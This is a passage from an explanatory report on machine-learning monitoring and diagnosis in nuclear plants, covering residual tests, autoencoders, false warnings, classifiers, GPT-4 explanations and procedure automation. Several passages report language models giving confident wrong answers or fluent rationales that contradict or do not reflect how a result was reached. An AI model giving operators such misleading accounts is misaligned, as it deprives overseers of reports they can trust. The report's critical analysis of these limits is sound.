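With α = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the thresholds are about 6.9 and −4.6. After a "healthy" result, the total resets to zero and the test starts again.

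If the residuals have shifted by one standard deviation and *M* is set to match, the total rises by an average of half a point per reading, and the test takes about 14 readings to confirm the shift. If the shift is half that size and *M* is again set to match, the total rises by an average of an eighth of a point per reading, and the test takes about 54 readings, roughly four times as many. Engineers have to choose *M* carefully, because a real shift smaller than *M*/2 moves the total towards "healthy".

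Suppose the noise in the pump's residual is 0.1 gallons a minute, *M* is also 0.1, and the monitor tests the residual hourly. The increment is 10 × (r − 0.05), so a residual of 0.12 adds 0.7 to the total and a residual of 0.02 subtracts 0.3. If leak-off rose by 0.1 gallons a minute each week, the total would start to climb steadily near the end of the first week. The warning would come early in the second week, at a leak-off of about 3.1 gallons a minute. The fixed alarm would sound about four months later.

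A real monitor would probably be slower because flow readings are noisy. In the NRC review's nine-sensor model, a steam or feedwater flow sensor had to drift by 1.6 to 3.6 per cent of its range before the monitor could detect a fault with confidence, compared with less than 0.2 per cent for a steam pressure sensor. The arithmetic also assumes that the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the next. When a disturbance lasts several hours, the test counts the same evidence repeatedly and gives more false warnings than α implies.

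### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same job as kernel regression. It compresses the readings through a layer too small to hold them all separately, called the bottleneck, and then reconstructs them. To do this well, it has to learn how the signals depend on each other. The reconstruction is accurate for combinations of readings similar to those in the training data and poor for others, so a large reconstruction error is a reason to investigate.

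An engineer can look up the past states a kernel model used for an estimate, whereas an autoencoder has only its weights, which are hard to interpret. But an autoencoder can learn patterns that unfold over time, and it doesn't have to search stored examples for every estimate. The second volume of the NRC's *Technical Review* records that in 2007 the agency considered neural networks inherently nondeterministic and too unpredictable for key safety functions such as monitoring the calibration of safety sensors. That objection is partly out of date. Training usually starts from random weights, so two attempts can produce different networks, but once engineers fix the weights, an ordinary network gives the same output for the same input.

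NRC staff have since built their own autoencoder. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) trained it on about four hours of simulated full-power operation. It monitored reactor power and, for each of two pumps, the flow and two seal pressures. They first set the warning threshold at the largest error in the training data, but doubled it because the error sometimes exceeded that level during normal operation. In 27 simulated runs with pump and seal faults of different sizes, the autoencoder detected every fault, after 7.4 seconds on average, and a second network correctly identified the type of fault each time.

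These results provide little evidence about a slowly wearing seal, since every fault in the test began instantaneously. The simulated data were also cleaner than a real plant's, and Villarreal and colleagues never tried the system on plant data or at reduced power. Their most useful test was of a fault they had not planned for, a leaking tube in a heat exchanger. The autoencoder could not distinguish it from normal operation. None of its seven signals responded enough to the leak, so a better network would not have helped.

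In *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing*, Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with a similar fault. They started with one kind of damage, a leak in the heat exchanger that protects a reactor coolant pump's seal from hot water, and looked for signals that respond to it. Their network used 53 inputs from a simulator to estimate the size of the leak, with separate data for the beginning, middle and end of the fuel's life. Starting with known faults makes it more likely that the sensors can detect them, but it doesn't protect against faults that nobody listed.

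### False warnings

A monitor that is almost always right about each signal can still produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a plant tests 500 signals every hour, with one chance in a thousand of a false warning each time:

500 × 24 × 0.001 = 12 false warnings a day

That is 360 in a 30-day month. If two real faults occur in the month and the monitor catches 95 per cent of real faults, it gives 1.9 true warnings on average:

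1.9 / (360 + 1.9) ≈ 0.5 per cent

Only about one warning in 190 points to a real problem. If each takes half an hour to check, someone spends six hours a day checking 12 warnings, nearly all of them false. Anyone doing that job would be tempted to close warnings without checking them, and could miss a real one because it looks much like the rest.

The sequential test improves on these figures because it doesn't reach a decision every hour. With the settings used for the pump, it takes about nine readings to clear a healthy signal, so 500 signals produce about 1,300 decisions and 1.3 false warnings a day. About one warning in twenty would be real. Engineers could also reduce α from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. False warnings would fall to about one every eleven weeks, but confirming a shift of one standard deviation would take 23 readings instead of 14. The extra nine hours would matter little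 for a seal that wears over months.

If this were the whole story, false warnings would be a solved problem. But the calculation covers only random noise, and many false warnings have other causes. A technician isolates a sensor for a test, or the crew switches from one pump to its standby, and several readings leave their usual pattern together. They stay there, so waiting for more readings only makes the monitor more certain. Other remedies deal with some of these cases, at a cost:

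- Engineers can raise *M* or the threshold, as Villarreal and colleagues did, but the monitor then misses smaller faults or finds them later.
- They can require two related signals to depart together. This removes many sensor faults, along with any machine fault that shows in only one place. A worn seal may for weeks show only in the leak-off.
- They can suppress warnings during maintenance and changes of power. Those are also times when people make mistakes and equipment fails.
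- They can have specialists screen the warnings before the plant sees them. This takes staff and time, and a specialist can dismiss a real fault.

The best remedy depends on how fast the fault develops. With slow wear, a plant has time to use a strict test and have a person screen the results. Neither helps much when a fault becomes serious within minutes, so the ordinary alarms and the protection system have to deal with it.

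### When the sensor is at fault

A residual shows that a reading and its estimate disagree, either because the machine has changed or because the sensor has. For the pump, a drifting flow meter and a worn seal produce the same residual of 0.44. An engineer can look for effects that only real wear would have, such as a lower flow into the reactor circuit. Identifying the cause is a separate task with its own tools, but how well it can be done depends on the instruments in place. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML High-Pressure Feedwater System* describes an analysis of which faults the existing sensors in one reactor's feedwater system could tell apart. The laboratory did the analysis for a utility that was still planning its monitoring centre, which is the right time to do it.

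Mistaking a bad sensor for a bad machine can lead to an unnecessary repair or even a shutdown. Dismissing a real equipment fault as a sensor error is more dangerous. The crew at Three Mile Island explained away readings that pointed to an open valve, and a monitor that labels an inconvenient reading "probable sensor fault" would make it easier for operators to dismiss.

Much of the early work aimed to find faulty sensors. Bye recalls that in the 1990s the Halden project used "neuro-fuzzy" systems to validate signals and check instrument calibration. These systems, which people would now call machine learning, combined neural networks with fuzzy logic, in which a plant state can belong partly to several categories. Halden introduced its monitoring system, PEANO, in 1995, originally with an auto-associative neural network. It has since applied the system at plants in several parts of the world.

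The industry wanted to avoid unnecessary manual calibration. Technicians traditionally calibrate safety instruments by hand at every refuelling, although fewer than 5 per cent need correction, according to the NRC review. The work can damage an instrument or leave it wrongly adjusted. In 2000 the NRC accepted the general idea of using monitoring to decide which sensors need calibration, but it listed 14 requirements a plant must meet before calibrating safety sensors less often. Under the proposed scheme, technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group at every refuelling, and no sensor could go more than eight years without calibration. The manual check matters because a model that compares similar sensors may not detect the error if they all drift the same way.

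### When the model is at fault

A monitor learns what is normal from its training data, so if the data contain a fault, it will classify that fault as normal. The NRC review tested this by deliberately corrupting 30 of the 30,000 training points, or 0.1 per cent, in a model of three sensors that all measured the same water level. The correlation between two of these sensors dropped from 0.99 to 0.50. One of the review's two methods for calculating uncertainty then gave limits that should have contained 95 per cent of one sensor's residuals but contained only 26 per cent. A nine-sensor model was much less affected by the same corruption because it had more good readings to offset the bad ones.

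Such outliers are at least easy to see on a graph. When the researchers instead froze one level sensor at its average value for half the training period, its correlations with the others barely changed, because the true level had hardly moved either. Automatic cleaning can find a frozen signal if it is programmed to look for one, but it can easily miss a small drift. The review recommends that a designated person inspect all training data by eye. Inspecting 500 signals is tedious, and a manager short of time will be tempted to skip it. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish regulator, still lists the quality and quantity of training data among the main obstacles.

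New operating conditions cause a different problem. A plant changes with the season, repairs, new fuel and reduced power, but a kernel model can only average the states it has stored. When the researchers tested models built on high-power data with readings from lower power, the errors and uncertainties rose so much that the results were useless. The model still produces an estimate in such conditions, and the user cannot tell from the estimate alone that it is worthless. Halden addressed this with a separate reliability check, which is now common in the industry. The score is 0 if a reading lies outside the range of the training data, and otherwise depends on how close the reading is to the nearest stored state. The display can then show a warning to disregard the monitor. Unfortunately, the score is likely to be lowest during an unusual disturbance.

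Adding new data to a model that no longer fits can hide a slow fault. Suppose engineers retrain the pump monitor every Sunday with the past week's readings. If leak-off rises by 0.1 gallons a week, the model always has a stored state within about 0.1 of the current flow. The residual stays too small for the test to flag, and the monitor reports a healthy pump until the fixed alarm sounds. The NRC review states that people must confirm new data to be free of faults before adding it, but a slow fault is hard to see in one week's data. It would be safer to also keep an unchanged copy of the first model and check how far the two have diverged. Ordinary ageing will also make them diverge, so somebody has to decide from time to time how much ageing is acceptable.

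### Results from operating plants

The best-documented recent case comes from Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. In 2022, Constellation began testing software from Blue Wave AI Labs there and at its Peach Bottom plant. In 2023, the software identified sensors in the core of Limerick Unit 2 that seemed to be out of calibration, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024). The plant took these sensors offline and kept running. At the next calibration, staff confirmed that the sensors had been giving wrong readings.

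Blue Wave's presentation *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2023) gives figures for what is probably the same event, though it doesn't name the plant. A large boiling-water reactor has up to 172 fixed neutron detectors in its core. The plant uses their readings to calculate how close the hottest part of the fuel is to its permitted output, where 1 is the limit. The calculated value had risen to 0.975 and was still rising, while Blue Wave's model predicted about 0.92. The operators suspected bad detectors but had no quick way to check. Blue Wave ranked all the detectors from most to least suspect and found problems with seven. Bypassing these reduced the value to 0.955. The plant then recalibrated the detectors with a probe that travels through the core, and the value fell to 0.92. Without these corrections, the plant would eventually have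 had to reduce power.

This is good evidence because the travelling probe measured the neutrons independently of the model. The software also did something the operators could not do themselves in time. But the account comes from the vendor, and the Department of Energy paid for the work. Neither source reports how often the software flagged a good detector or missed a bad one. Blue Wave reports an average error of 3 per cent across the 172 detectors for estimates from a model trained on one reactor, but a few of those estimates could still be poor.

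Following the advice to disregard the seven detectors made the fuel appear further from its limit and saved the company money. If the detectors had been right, disregarding them would have hidden a real loss of safety margin. A plant should therefore require stronger evidence to discard a reading that calls for caution than to discard one that doesn't, and should do the independent calibration earlier where it can.

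Older systems also caught real faults. The second volume of the NRC review reports that SmartSignal installed a monitor on all three units at Palo Verde in Arizona. The monitor used a patented method from Argonne that is related to kernel regression but more complex, and the reviewers saw no advantage in the added complexity. It detected a failed temperature sensor in the reactor circuit and the failure of a reactor coolant pump's seal, the same component as in the example. Some two decades before the present software, EPRI tried another system at six plants, including Limerick.

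These cases show that monitors can find real faults in working plants, including faults in pump seals, but not how many warnings staff had to review to find them. A utility that wants to justify a monitoring centre, where specialists watch equipment at several plants, needs its own count of warnings, real faults, missed faults and hours spent. It should start counting before it installs the software, so that it knows what its staff were already catching.

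### Who gets the warning

In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory compares the industry's present use of AI to a car's forward-collision warning. In both cases, the software alerts a person but does not act itself. The comparison is misleading about who receives the alert, however. A collision warning goes to the driver, who has a second or two to respond, whereas warnings about equipment condition often go to system engineers, who according to Bye are not responsible for watching the plant in real time. At Limerick, too, the ranking of suspect detectors came from the vendor's analysts, not from a new alarm in the control room.

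Warnings about slow faults are better sent to an engineer than to the control-room crew. An engineer can compare six weeks of data from four pumps, look up past repairs and ask a technician to check the flow meter. The crew does not have time for these checks, and 12 false warnings a day would add to its nuisance alarms.

The arrangement does have a drawback for operators, because knowledge of the plant moves out of the control room. An engineer may have been worried about pump A for a month while the crew on shift sees four normal readings. If the seal then starts to fail quickly at night, the crew needs to know about the engineer's concern. The plant can address this with little effort by including open warnings in the shift turnover, with the trend and the engineer's current opinion. The engineers also need a rule for when to hand responsibility for a warning to the shift manager, for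 instance if the leak-off would reach the plant's limit before the next planned outage.

The absence of a warning can also mislead operators, because the pump may be running in conditions outside the range the model can assess. A display that distinguishes "no fault found" from "unable to assess" would address this, but it couldn't reveal a fault that doesn't show in the sensor data.

Even a monitor that only engineers use can change what operators see. When the plant bypassed the seven detectors, it altered the calculation that shows the crew how much margin the fuel has. Blue Wave also offers "virtual" detectors, whose estimates can replace readings from a detector that is out of service. The crew would then see a model's estimate where it is used to seeing a measurement. The estimate comes from the remaining detectors, so it can't be used to check them independently, and it may be wrong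 in conditions unlike those in the training data. Operators need to see at a glance which values are estimates, and they need a licensed colleague or a procedure to tell them what actions they may base on an estimate.

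## Turning a warning into a diagnosis operators can check

A residual shows that something has changed, but not what. Operators need at least a working idea of the cause to choose an abnormal operating procedure. The emergency procedures written after Three Mile Island start from symptoms, so help with identifying a cause matters most before an emergency, while the disturbance is still small. A large pressurised water reactor has many complicated abnormal procedures, and crews under time pressure can struggle to pick the right one, as Cho and Lee (2026) point out in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*. A wrong or late choice can let a disturbance grow into an emergency.

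Software can infer a cause by comparing the readings with simulated faults or by reasoning from the physics of the plant. A language model can then put the result into words or look up documents about it. These methods give operators very different evidence to check.

### Classifiers trained on simulated faults

Real faults are too rare to train on, so engineers run a plant simulator many times with different faults, label each run with its fault, and train a neural network to identify the fault from the readings. These networks generally score well on the faults they were trained to recognise, as the NRC staff's network for recirculation pumps did.

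A typical classifier computes a raw score *z* for each cause on its list and converts the scores to percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in a cause = exp(its *z*) / sum of exp(*z*) for all listed causes

Suppose a classifier for the pump seal covers three causes. It scores seal wear at 2.0, a drifting flow transmitter at 0.5 and a blocked injection line at −1.0. The softmax formula converts these scores to 78.6, 17.5 and 3.9 per cent. If an unfamiliar fault fits all three causes badly and every score is 5 points lower, the percentages stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. They also have to add up to 100, even if the true cause isn't on the list. A confidence of 79 per cent therefore means that seal wear fits better than the other two causes, but an operator will probably read it as a four-in-five chance that the seal is worn.

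The percentages can mislead even when the list is complete. If engineers simulated equal numbers of worn seals and bad transmitters, the classifier treats both as equally common. If it then gives 80 per cent to wear and 20 per cent to the transmitter, the odds are 4 to 1 for wear. But if transmitters at this plant fail three times as often as seals wear, the correct odds are 4 to 3, or 57 per cent for wear. Engineers can make this correction from repair records, if the records are good enough.

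Cho and Lee list three barriers to using classifiers in plants. The models can behave unpredictably in situations outside their training, faulty instruments can cause wrong diagnoses, and simulator data differ from plant data. A simulated pump has no repair history, and simulated sensors agree perfectly unless someone programs in discrepancies. A useful test is to leave one fault out of the training and then present it to the classifier. If the classifier diagnoses something else with high confidence, it needs a reliability check like Halden's to withhold the diagnosis. Engineers should also test the classifier on recorded events from real plants, even if they have only a few.

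Researchers have tried to make classifiers easier to question, as in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022). A common method estimates how much each reading contributed to the result, which helps an engineer notice when a classifier relies on an irrelevant signal. The method helps less when an instrument is faulty. If the leak-off transmitter has drifted, its reading will probably contribute most to a diagnosis of seal wear, and the explanation will look reasonable.

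### Reasoning from physical models

PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory, doesn't need examples of faults. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, explain how it works. Engineers write equations that the readings must satisfy when the plant is healthy. In a heat exchanger, for instance, the hot side must lose as much heat as the cold side gains. With the same liquid on both sides and no heat lost to the room, the residual is:

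residual = hot flow × (hot inlet − hot outlet) − cold flow × (cold outlet − cold inlet)

If this is clearly different from zero, one of the six readings is wrong or something in the equipment has changed. A single equation can't show which. PRO-AID therefore uses several, each with a different combination of sensors, and looks for a fault that would affect all the equations that have failed and no others. Where a measurement is missing, it can calculate the value from the others, creating a "virtual sensor".

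Dave and colleagues tested this on a heat exchanger in a liquid-sodium facility at Argonne. Staff added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple, TC 117, at the hot outlet. About a minute later, once the software had enough readings to rule out noise, five residuals were active. Their pattern matched only one fault on the list, an error in TC 117.

All five failed equations use both TC 117 and the flow meter FT 103, so the failures alone don't show which one is faulty. Ruling out the flow meter requires an equation that includes it and still holds. Anyone checking such a diagnosis therefore needs to see the equations that passed as well as the ones that failed.

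This was a single test with a sudden, fairly large sensor error. It shows that the method can work on real equipment, but it doesn't give an error rate, and it didn't include slow drift, a damaged component or two faults at once. The physical approach has the advantage that operators can put the readings into the equation and repeat the calculation themselves. It can also report that no listed fault explains the pattern, which softmax alone cannot do. But engineers have to fit parts of the model to plant data, and the method can't distinguish two faults that violate the same equations.

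### Language models that explain and retrieve

Dave and colleagues then added a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, so that operators could ask about the diagnosis in ordinary English. A program they call a symbolic engine gave GPT-4 information about the plant's sensors, equations and possible faults, along with the current residuals and statistics on recent readings. The program had to be selective because that version of GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text.

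Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes Argonne's press release, which states that constraining the model in this way "acts to eliminate hallucinations". The answers printed in the paper don't support such a strong claim. GPT-4 named the right thermocouple. When the researchers asked why it had ruled out the other faults, its output correctly stated that they would have triggered a different set of residuals, but didn't identify those residuals, so an operator would have had nothing to check.

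The answer about TC 119, a healthy thermocouple, is worse. GPT-4 reported that the sensor's average reading was rising and its readings were becoming less consistent, then concluded that it was operating normally. The paper counts this answer as correct, and the conclusion was, but the reasons given for it suggest a fault. A careful operator might have rejected a true statement because of them. Supplying the right data can keep a language model from inventing a sensor, but it doesn't ensure that the model interprets a trend properly.

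Engineers at Texas A&M University are working on similar assistants. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a language model with a three-loop test rig and a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rig. The same group's AROMA-GPT also joins a language model to a digital twin, for remote monitoring and control of advanced reactors. A plant considering such a system needs separate results on how well the twin predicts temperatures and flows and how often the assistant's statements about them are true, because good results for the twin are no evidence that the assistant is accurate.

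A language model can also help before any fault occurs, by reading plant documents and building a diagnostic model from them. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) tested this on a nuclear example. Over five runs, the software extracted more than 90 per cent of the critical logic correctly, such as whether a function needs both of two pumps or only one. In a system with 50 such items, 90 per cent accuracy would leave five wrong, and each error would affect every later diagnosis that used it. But engineers can take as long as they need to review the extracted logic, unlike a crew that is given a new paragraph to read during a disturbance.

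GPT-4 is now well out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times in a row averaged only 86 per cent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent.

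These aren't error rates for reactor diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some model had already got wrong, and the models had no tools or plant data. The pattern of errors is more informative for a plant than the totals:

- About half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking again would not expose these errors.
- Different companies' models often failed on the same question. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 failed on the same variant, so a second model is not an independent check.
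- In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a problem and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A disturbance that resembles a well-known event in all but one reading invites the same mistake.
- Errors in reading images made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little with them. It is safer to give a model the numbers than a picture of a trend graph.

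An operator also cannot rely on the tone of an answer. Only 7 per cent of wrong answers from OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 39 per cent for Anthropic's, so most wrong answers from each company's models sounded sure.

### A display with several candidates

Better models would not settle what the crew should see. Cho and Lee start from the operator's work instead of the software's. They list what people do in an abnormal situation, what can go wrong at each step, and what information might prevent it. An operator may miss an alarm among many others, believe a faulty sensor, mistake the cause or misjudge the time available. The display they designed for a plant's computerised control room provides:

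- possible diagnoses, each with a confidence level
- the reasons, on a plant diagram that colours each system by its contribution to the diagnosis
- the entry conditions of the matching abnormal procedure, each marked true or false
- a warning if a reading may come from a faulty instrument
- the time left before the reactor trips, which means that it shuts down automatically

Selecting any of these shows the underlying readings, limits and trends on the same screen. A button next to the diagnosis opens the procedure.

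Cho and Lee avoid a single confirmed verdict because different faults can produce similar symptoms. Operators who see two plausible causes can look for a reading that separates them, and are less likely to look only for confirmation of one. But by default, a yellow panel shows only the top diagnosis, and the operator has to select it to see the alternatives, which a busy crew may never do. The panel would be better if it showed the top two diagnoses side by side whenever their confidence is close, along with an entry for "none of these".

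The entry conditions are the easiest part to check, because the operator can compare them with the written procedure and the gauges. But they are not fully independent of the diagnosis, because a drifting transmitter can cause the classifier to give a wrong diagnosis and also make an entry condition appear true. The instrument warning is meant to catch this, but it appears only when the software detects a fault, so its absence doesn't prove the instruments are sound.

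The paper presents a design but reports no test with operators, so Cho and Lee's statement that the display reduces mental workload is only a reasonable expectation. They plan to connect the display to a simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

### How much of the software to show

Designers often promise "transparency", but the word has two nearly opposite meanings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses "seeing-into" transparency to mean that the operator can observe what the automation is for, how it works, what it is doing and what effect it has. "Seeing-through" transparency means that the automation works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it, like the stability control in a car.

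The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers choose the second kind for the wrong system. Its flight-control software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing left the software out of the crew manual and the transition training because it didn't expect pilots to have to deal with it. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated the software, and the pilots fought a system they couldn't identify. Hiding a control-room diagnostic aid in this way would make no sense, since its only purpose is to give operators something to consider.

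Designers must still decide what to make visible. Operators can learn the actual logic of a simple controller, but even the developers of a large neural network cannot follow all of its logic. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) describes one attempt to look inside a neural network. The researchers adapted a small language model to material on boiling-water reactors, found the artificial neurons whose activity had changed most, and silenced them to see what they did. This may help developers and perhaps regulators, but a reactor operator can't use a list of neurons.

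Skraaning and colleagues suggest "attainable comprehension" for opaque systems, meaning a simplified rationale that lets operators judge a result without understanding the whole model. For diagnosis, the most useful rationale is about the plant. It should show which readings support or contradict each possible cause, and what the crew should expect to see next if that cause is correct. If the software also acts on the plant, operators need to see what it is doing to valves and pumps. Software can generate a plausible reason that had little to do with how the model reached its result, so operators should treat the rationale as a claim to test against the instruments.

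It is less certain than vendors tend to suggest that such explanations help people catch errors. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that more transparency made people's use of automation more accurate. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports simulator studies with licensed nuclear crews, found benefits for controllers and other component-level automation but could not replicate them for software that carried out procedures. A diagnostic model is neither component-level automation nor procedure software. Many explanations are fluent but can't expose a wrong diagnosis. To do that, an explanation must include something that would look different if the diagnosis were false, and the operator must be able to check it without relying on the same sensor or model.

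### Seal wear or a bad transmitter

Suppose the software now examines pump A, whose leak-off reading has risen from 3.0 to 3.6 gallons a minute. It assigns a 70 per cent probability to seal wear and 30 per cent to a faulty flow transmitter. A language model generates an accompanying explanation that leak-off has increased gradually over six weeks while seal temperatures have remained stable, which is consistent with wear. The explanation is accurate, but it does not help distinguish between the two causes, because a slowly drifting transmitter would produce the same readings.

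The table shows what the crew should expect in each case, assuming that the plant still injects 8 gallons a minute and that the drift accounts for the whole rise.

| Reading | If the seal is worn | If the transmitter has drifted | Separates the causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A leak-off transmitter | 3.6 | 3.6 | No |
| Leak-off from the other three pumps | Normal | Normal | No |
| Temperatures near the seal | Flat | Flat | No |
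| Injection flow | 8.0 | 8.0 | No |
| Separate measurement of leak-off | 3.6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Separate measurement of flow down into the reactor circuit | 4.4 | 5.0 | Yes |

The crew is most likely to misread the temperatures. These would not rise until the upward flow exceeded the 8 gallons injected, so they cannot show whether the seal is worn or the transmitter is faulty. An operator who expects a worn seal to run hot might therefore blame the transmitter without good reason. The normal readings from the other pumps make a shared cause, such as warmer injection water, less likely.

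The downward flow has to be measured directly. If the display calculates it as injection minus leak-off, it will show 8.0 − 3.6 = 4.4 in both cases. That figure would look like a second piece of evidence for seal wear, but it would depend on the same suspect transmitter as the first.

A technician could measure the leak-off with a portable meter, if the pipe is accessible during operation. Say the meter shows 3.1 gallons a minute, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The reading is 2.5 standard deviations below the 3.6 expected from a worn seal and 0.5 above the 3.0 expected from a bad transmitter. The ratio of the two probabilities is:

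exp(−2.5²/2) / exp(−0.5²/2) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.05

Multiplying the software's odds of 7 to 3 in favour of wear by 0.05 gives about 0.12 to 1, so the probability of wear drops from 70 to about 10 per cent. One independent measurement was enough to reverse the software's ranking of the two causes, and the crew didn't need to know how the model works. The calculation assumes that one of the two causes is right and that 70 per cent was a fair starting estimate.

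Until somebody takes that measurement, the crew should treat the higher leak-off as real, keep to the pump's normal limits and record both possible causes at turnover. After the measurement, they should also add up the flows. If separate meters show 3.6 gallons a minute going up and 5.0 going down, the total is 8.6, but the injection meter shows only 8.0. Neither of the causes suggested by the software explains that difference. The injection meter may be reading low, or one of the new measurements may be wrong, and an engineer needs to find out which before anyone orders a new seal.

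## Automating routine operator tasks

Once engineers have confirmed a fault, such as a worn pump seal, much of the crew's remaining work is routine. Operators check readings against a procedure, adjust flows and perhaps lower the reactor's power. Software can take over parts of this work, and the risk depends largely on how much authority it has. If the software fills in a checklist, an operator can catch a wrong entry before it affects the plant. If it moves the control rods, an error changes the reactor's power at once.

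### Following procedures

To carry out a written procedure, an operator reads a step, finds the right instrument or control, compares the reading with the text, acts, and marks the step as done. A colleague checks the important steps. With paper procedures, the operator has to do a lot of searching and can easily skip a line after an interruption.

Computer-based procedures gradually automate this work. The table uses an invented step: "If leak-off from pump A is above 5 gallons a minute, raise injection to 9."

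| Grade | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic text | Displays the step | Finds the leak-off reading, compares it with 5, adjusts the valve |
| Live readings | Displays the leak-off next to the step | Compares it with 5, adjusts the valve |
| Checked steps | Compares the reading with 5 and displays the result | Confirms the result, adjusts the valve |
| Linked controls | Also brings up the valve control on the same screen | Confirms the result, adjusts the valve from that screen |
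| Automatic execution | Carries out a series of steps and stops at preset points | Authorises the start, watches, approves each continuation |

The operator's job changes most when the software takes over comparing the readings. An operator who looks up a pump's leak-off flow may notice that it is unusual compared with the other three pumps. Software that only checks that one reading against a limit will pass the step if the reading is within the limit, even if the transmitter has failed.

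None of these grades requires AI, since a numerical comparison is simple to program. But most procedures were written for people. An instruction such as "normalize system X" can stand for several operations on several screens, and conventional software can't determine which.

In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to connect procedure text to the screens automatically. They used a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese plant whose two gas-cooled reactors together produce 210 megawatts. A tracking program recorded where people clicked, and the researchers used these records to map part of the control-room interface by hand. The map holds each item's name, its screen position and the menu that contains it. For each procedure step, AutoGraph looks up the item, works out the route through the menus and makes the clicks. To check one pressure, for instance, it opens the flowchart menu,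 the nuclear island, one system's display and finally the reading.

Six graduate students did five tasks on the simulator, 29 steps in all, with a reward for whoever finished fastest. AutoGraph was faster in every comparison, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

All 29 steps in the test involved checking a reading, such as whether a pressure was 13.86 megapascals. AutoGraph didn't open a valve, start a pump or choose between branches of a procedure. A program that already has the route to every reading should also click faster than a student who has to search for each one. The test is decent evidence that software can save search time, but it doesn't show whether software can run an operating procedure.

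The students made two errors on the same step, which asked them to check for a pressure of 7018684.0 pascals. Xiao and colleagues estimated a 0.82 per cent chance of error on this step, using an established method of human reliability analysis. If each student did the step once, the actual rate was two in six. Six attempts are too few to measure a rate, but the estimate looks too low for students in a hurry. Displaying the pressure as 7.02 megapascals might have prevented both errors without any automation.

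AutoGraph clicks through the menus as a person would, partly so that operators can watch it and come to trust it. But it relies on stored screen positions, so if an update moves a button, it may press a different one. A plant that uses such software only to collect readings should therefore give it an account that cannot operate equipment.

When software executes a procedure automatically, the operator still has to decide whether the procedure fits the situation, notice when a step makes no sense, and stop the sequence if necessary. This is harder when the software works faster than the operator can check. If the software completes a step every 2 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds to check one, then after a minute the software has completed 30 steps and the operator has checked 6. The software should therefore wait for the operator's approval before any step that is hard to reverse.

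### Changing power to match demand

Most American reactors run at full power for as long as possible, because fuel is a small part of their cost and reducing power saves little. When a reduction is necessary, the crew plans it and the operators carry it out. They move control rods or change the amount of boron, a neutron absorber dissolved in the reactor water, and adjust the turbine to match.

France can't run its plants this way, because reactors supply about two-thirds of its electricity. Many French reactors have followed demand since the 1980s, and small changes are automatic:

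1. Demand rises, and the grid's frequency falls slightly below 50 hertz.
2. The turbine controller opens the steam valves further, in proportion to the fall.
3. The turbine draws more heat from the steam generators, so cooler water returns to the reactor.
4. Cooler water slows neutrons more effectively, which speeds up the chain reaction a little without any control action.
5. The rod controller moves the rods until the water's average temperature matches the value that engineers have set for the new power.

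A signal from the grid operator can automatically shift a reactor's output by up to about 5 per cent of full power. For larger changes, the crew enters a target and a rate. French reactors can reduce their output to about 30 per cent of full power and raise it again, at up to 5 per cent a minute. German plants also adjusted their output automatically until the last one closed in 2023.

All of this is conventional automation. The European record is good evidence that crews can supervise automatic power changes year after year, but it provides little evidence about controllers that learn their behaviour from data.

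Reducing power from 100 to 50 per cent at 3 per cent a minute takes about 17 minutes, but the operators' work lasts longer. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel for several hours afterwards. The crew has to compensate with boron or control rods, then reverse the adjustment as the xenon decays. It must also keep power properly distributed between the top and bottom of the core. The crew can refuse a power change, for example if the shift manager wants steady conditions until pump A's seal is repaired. The grid operator has no information about the seal.

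Researchers hope AI can help with this planning. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) adds a learning system to supervise three conventional controllers, one for reactor power and two for the temperatures where water enters and leaves the core. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) applies the same technique to a salt-cooled reactor design and also accounts for the condition of the equipment.

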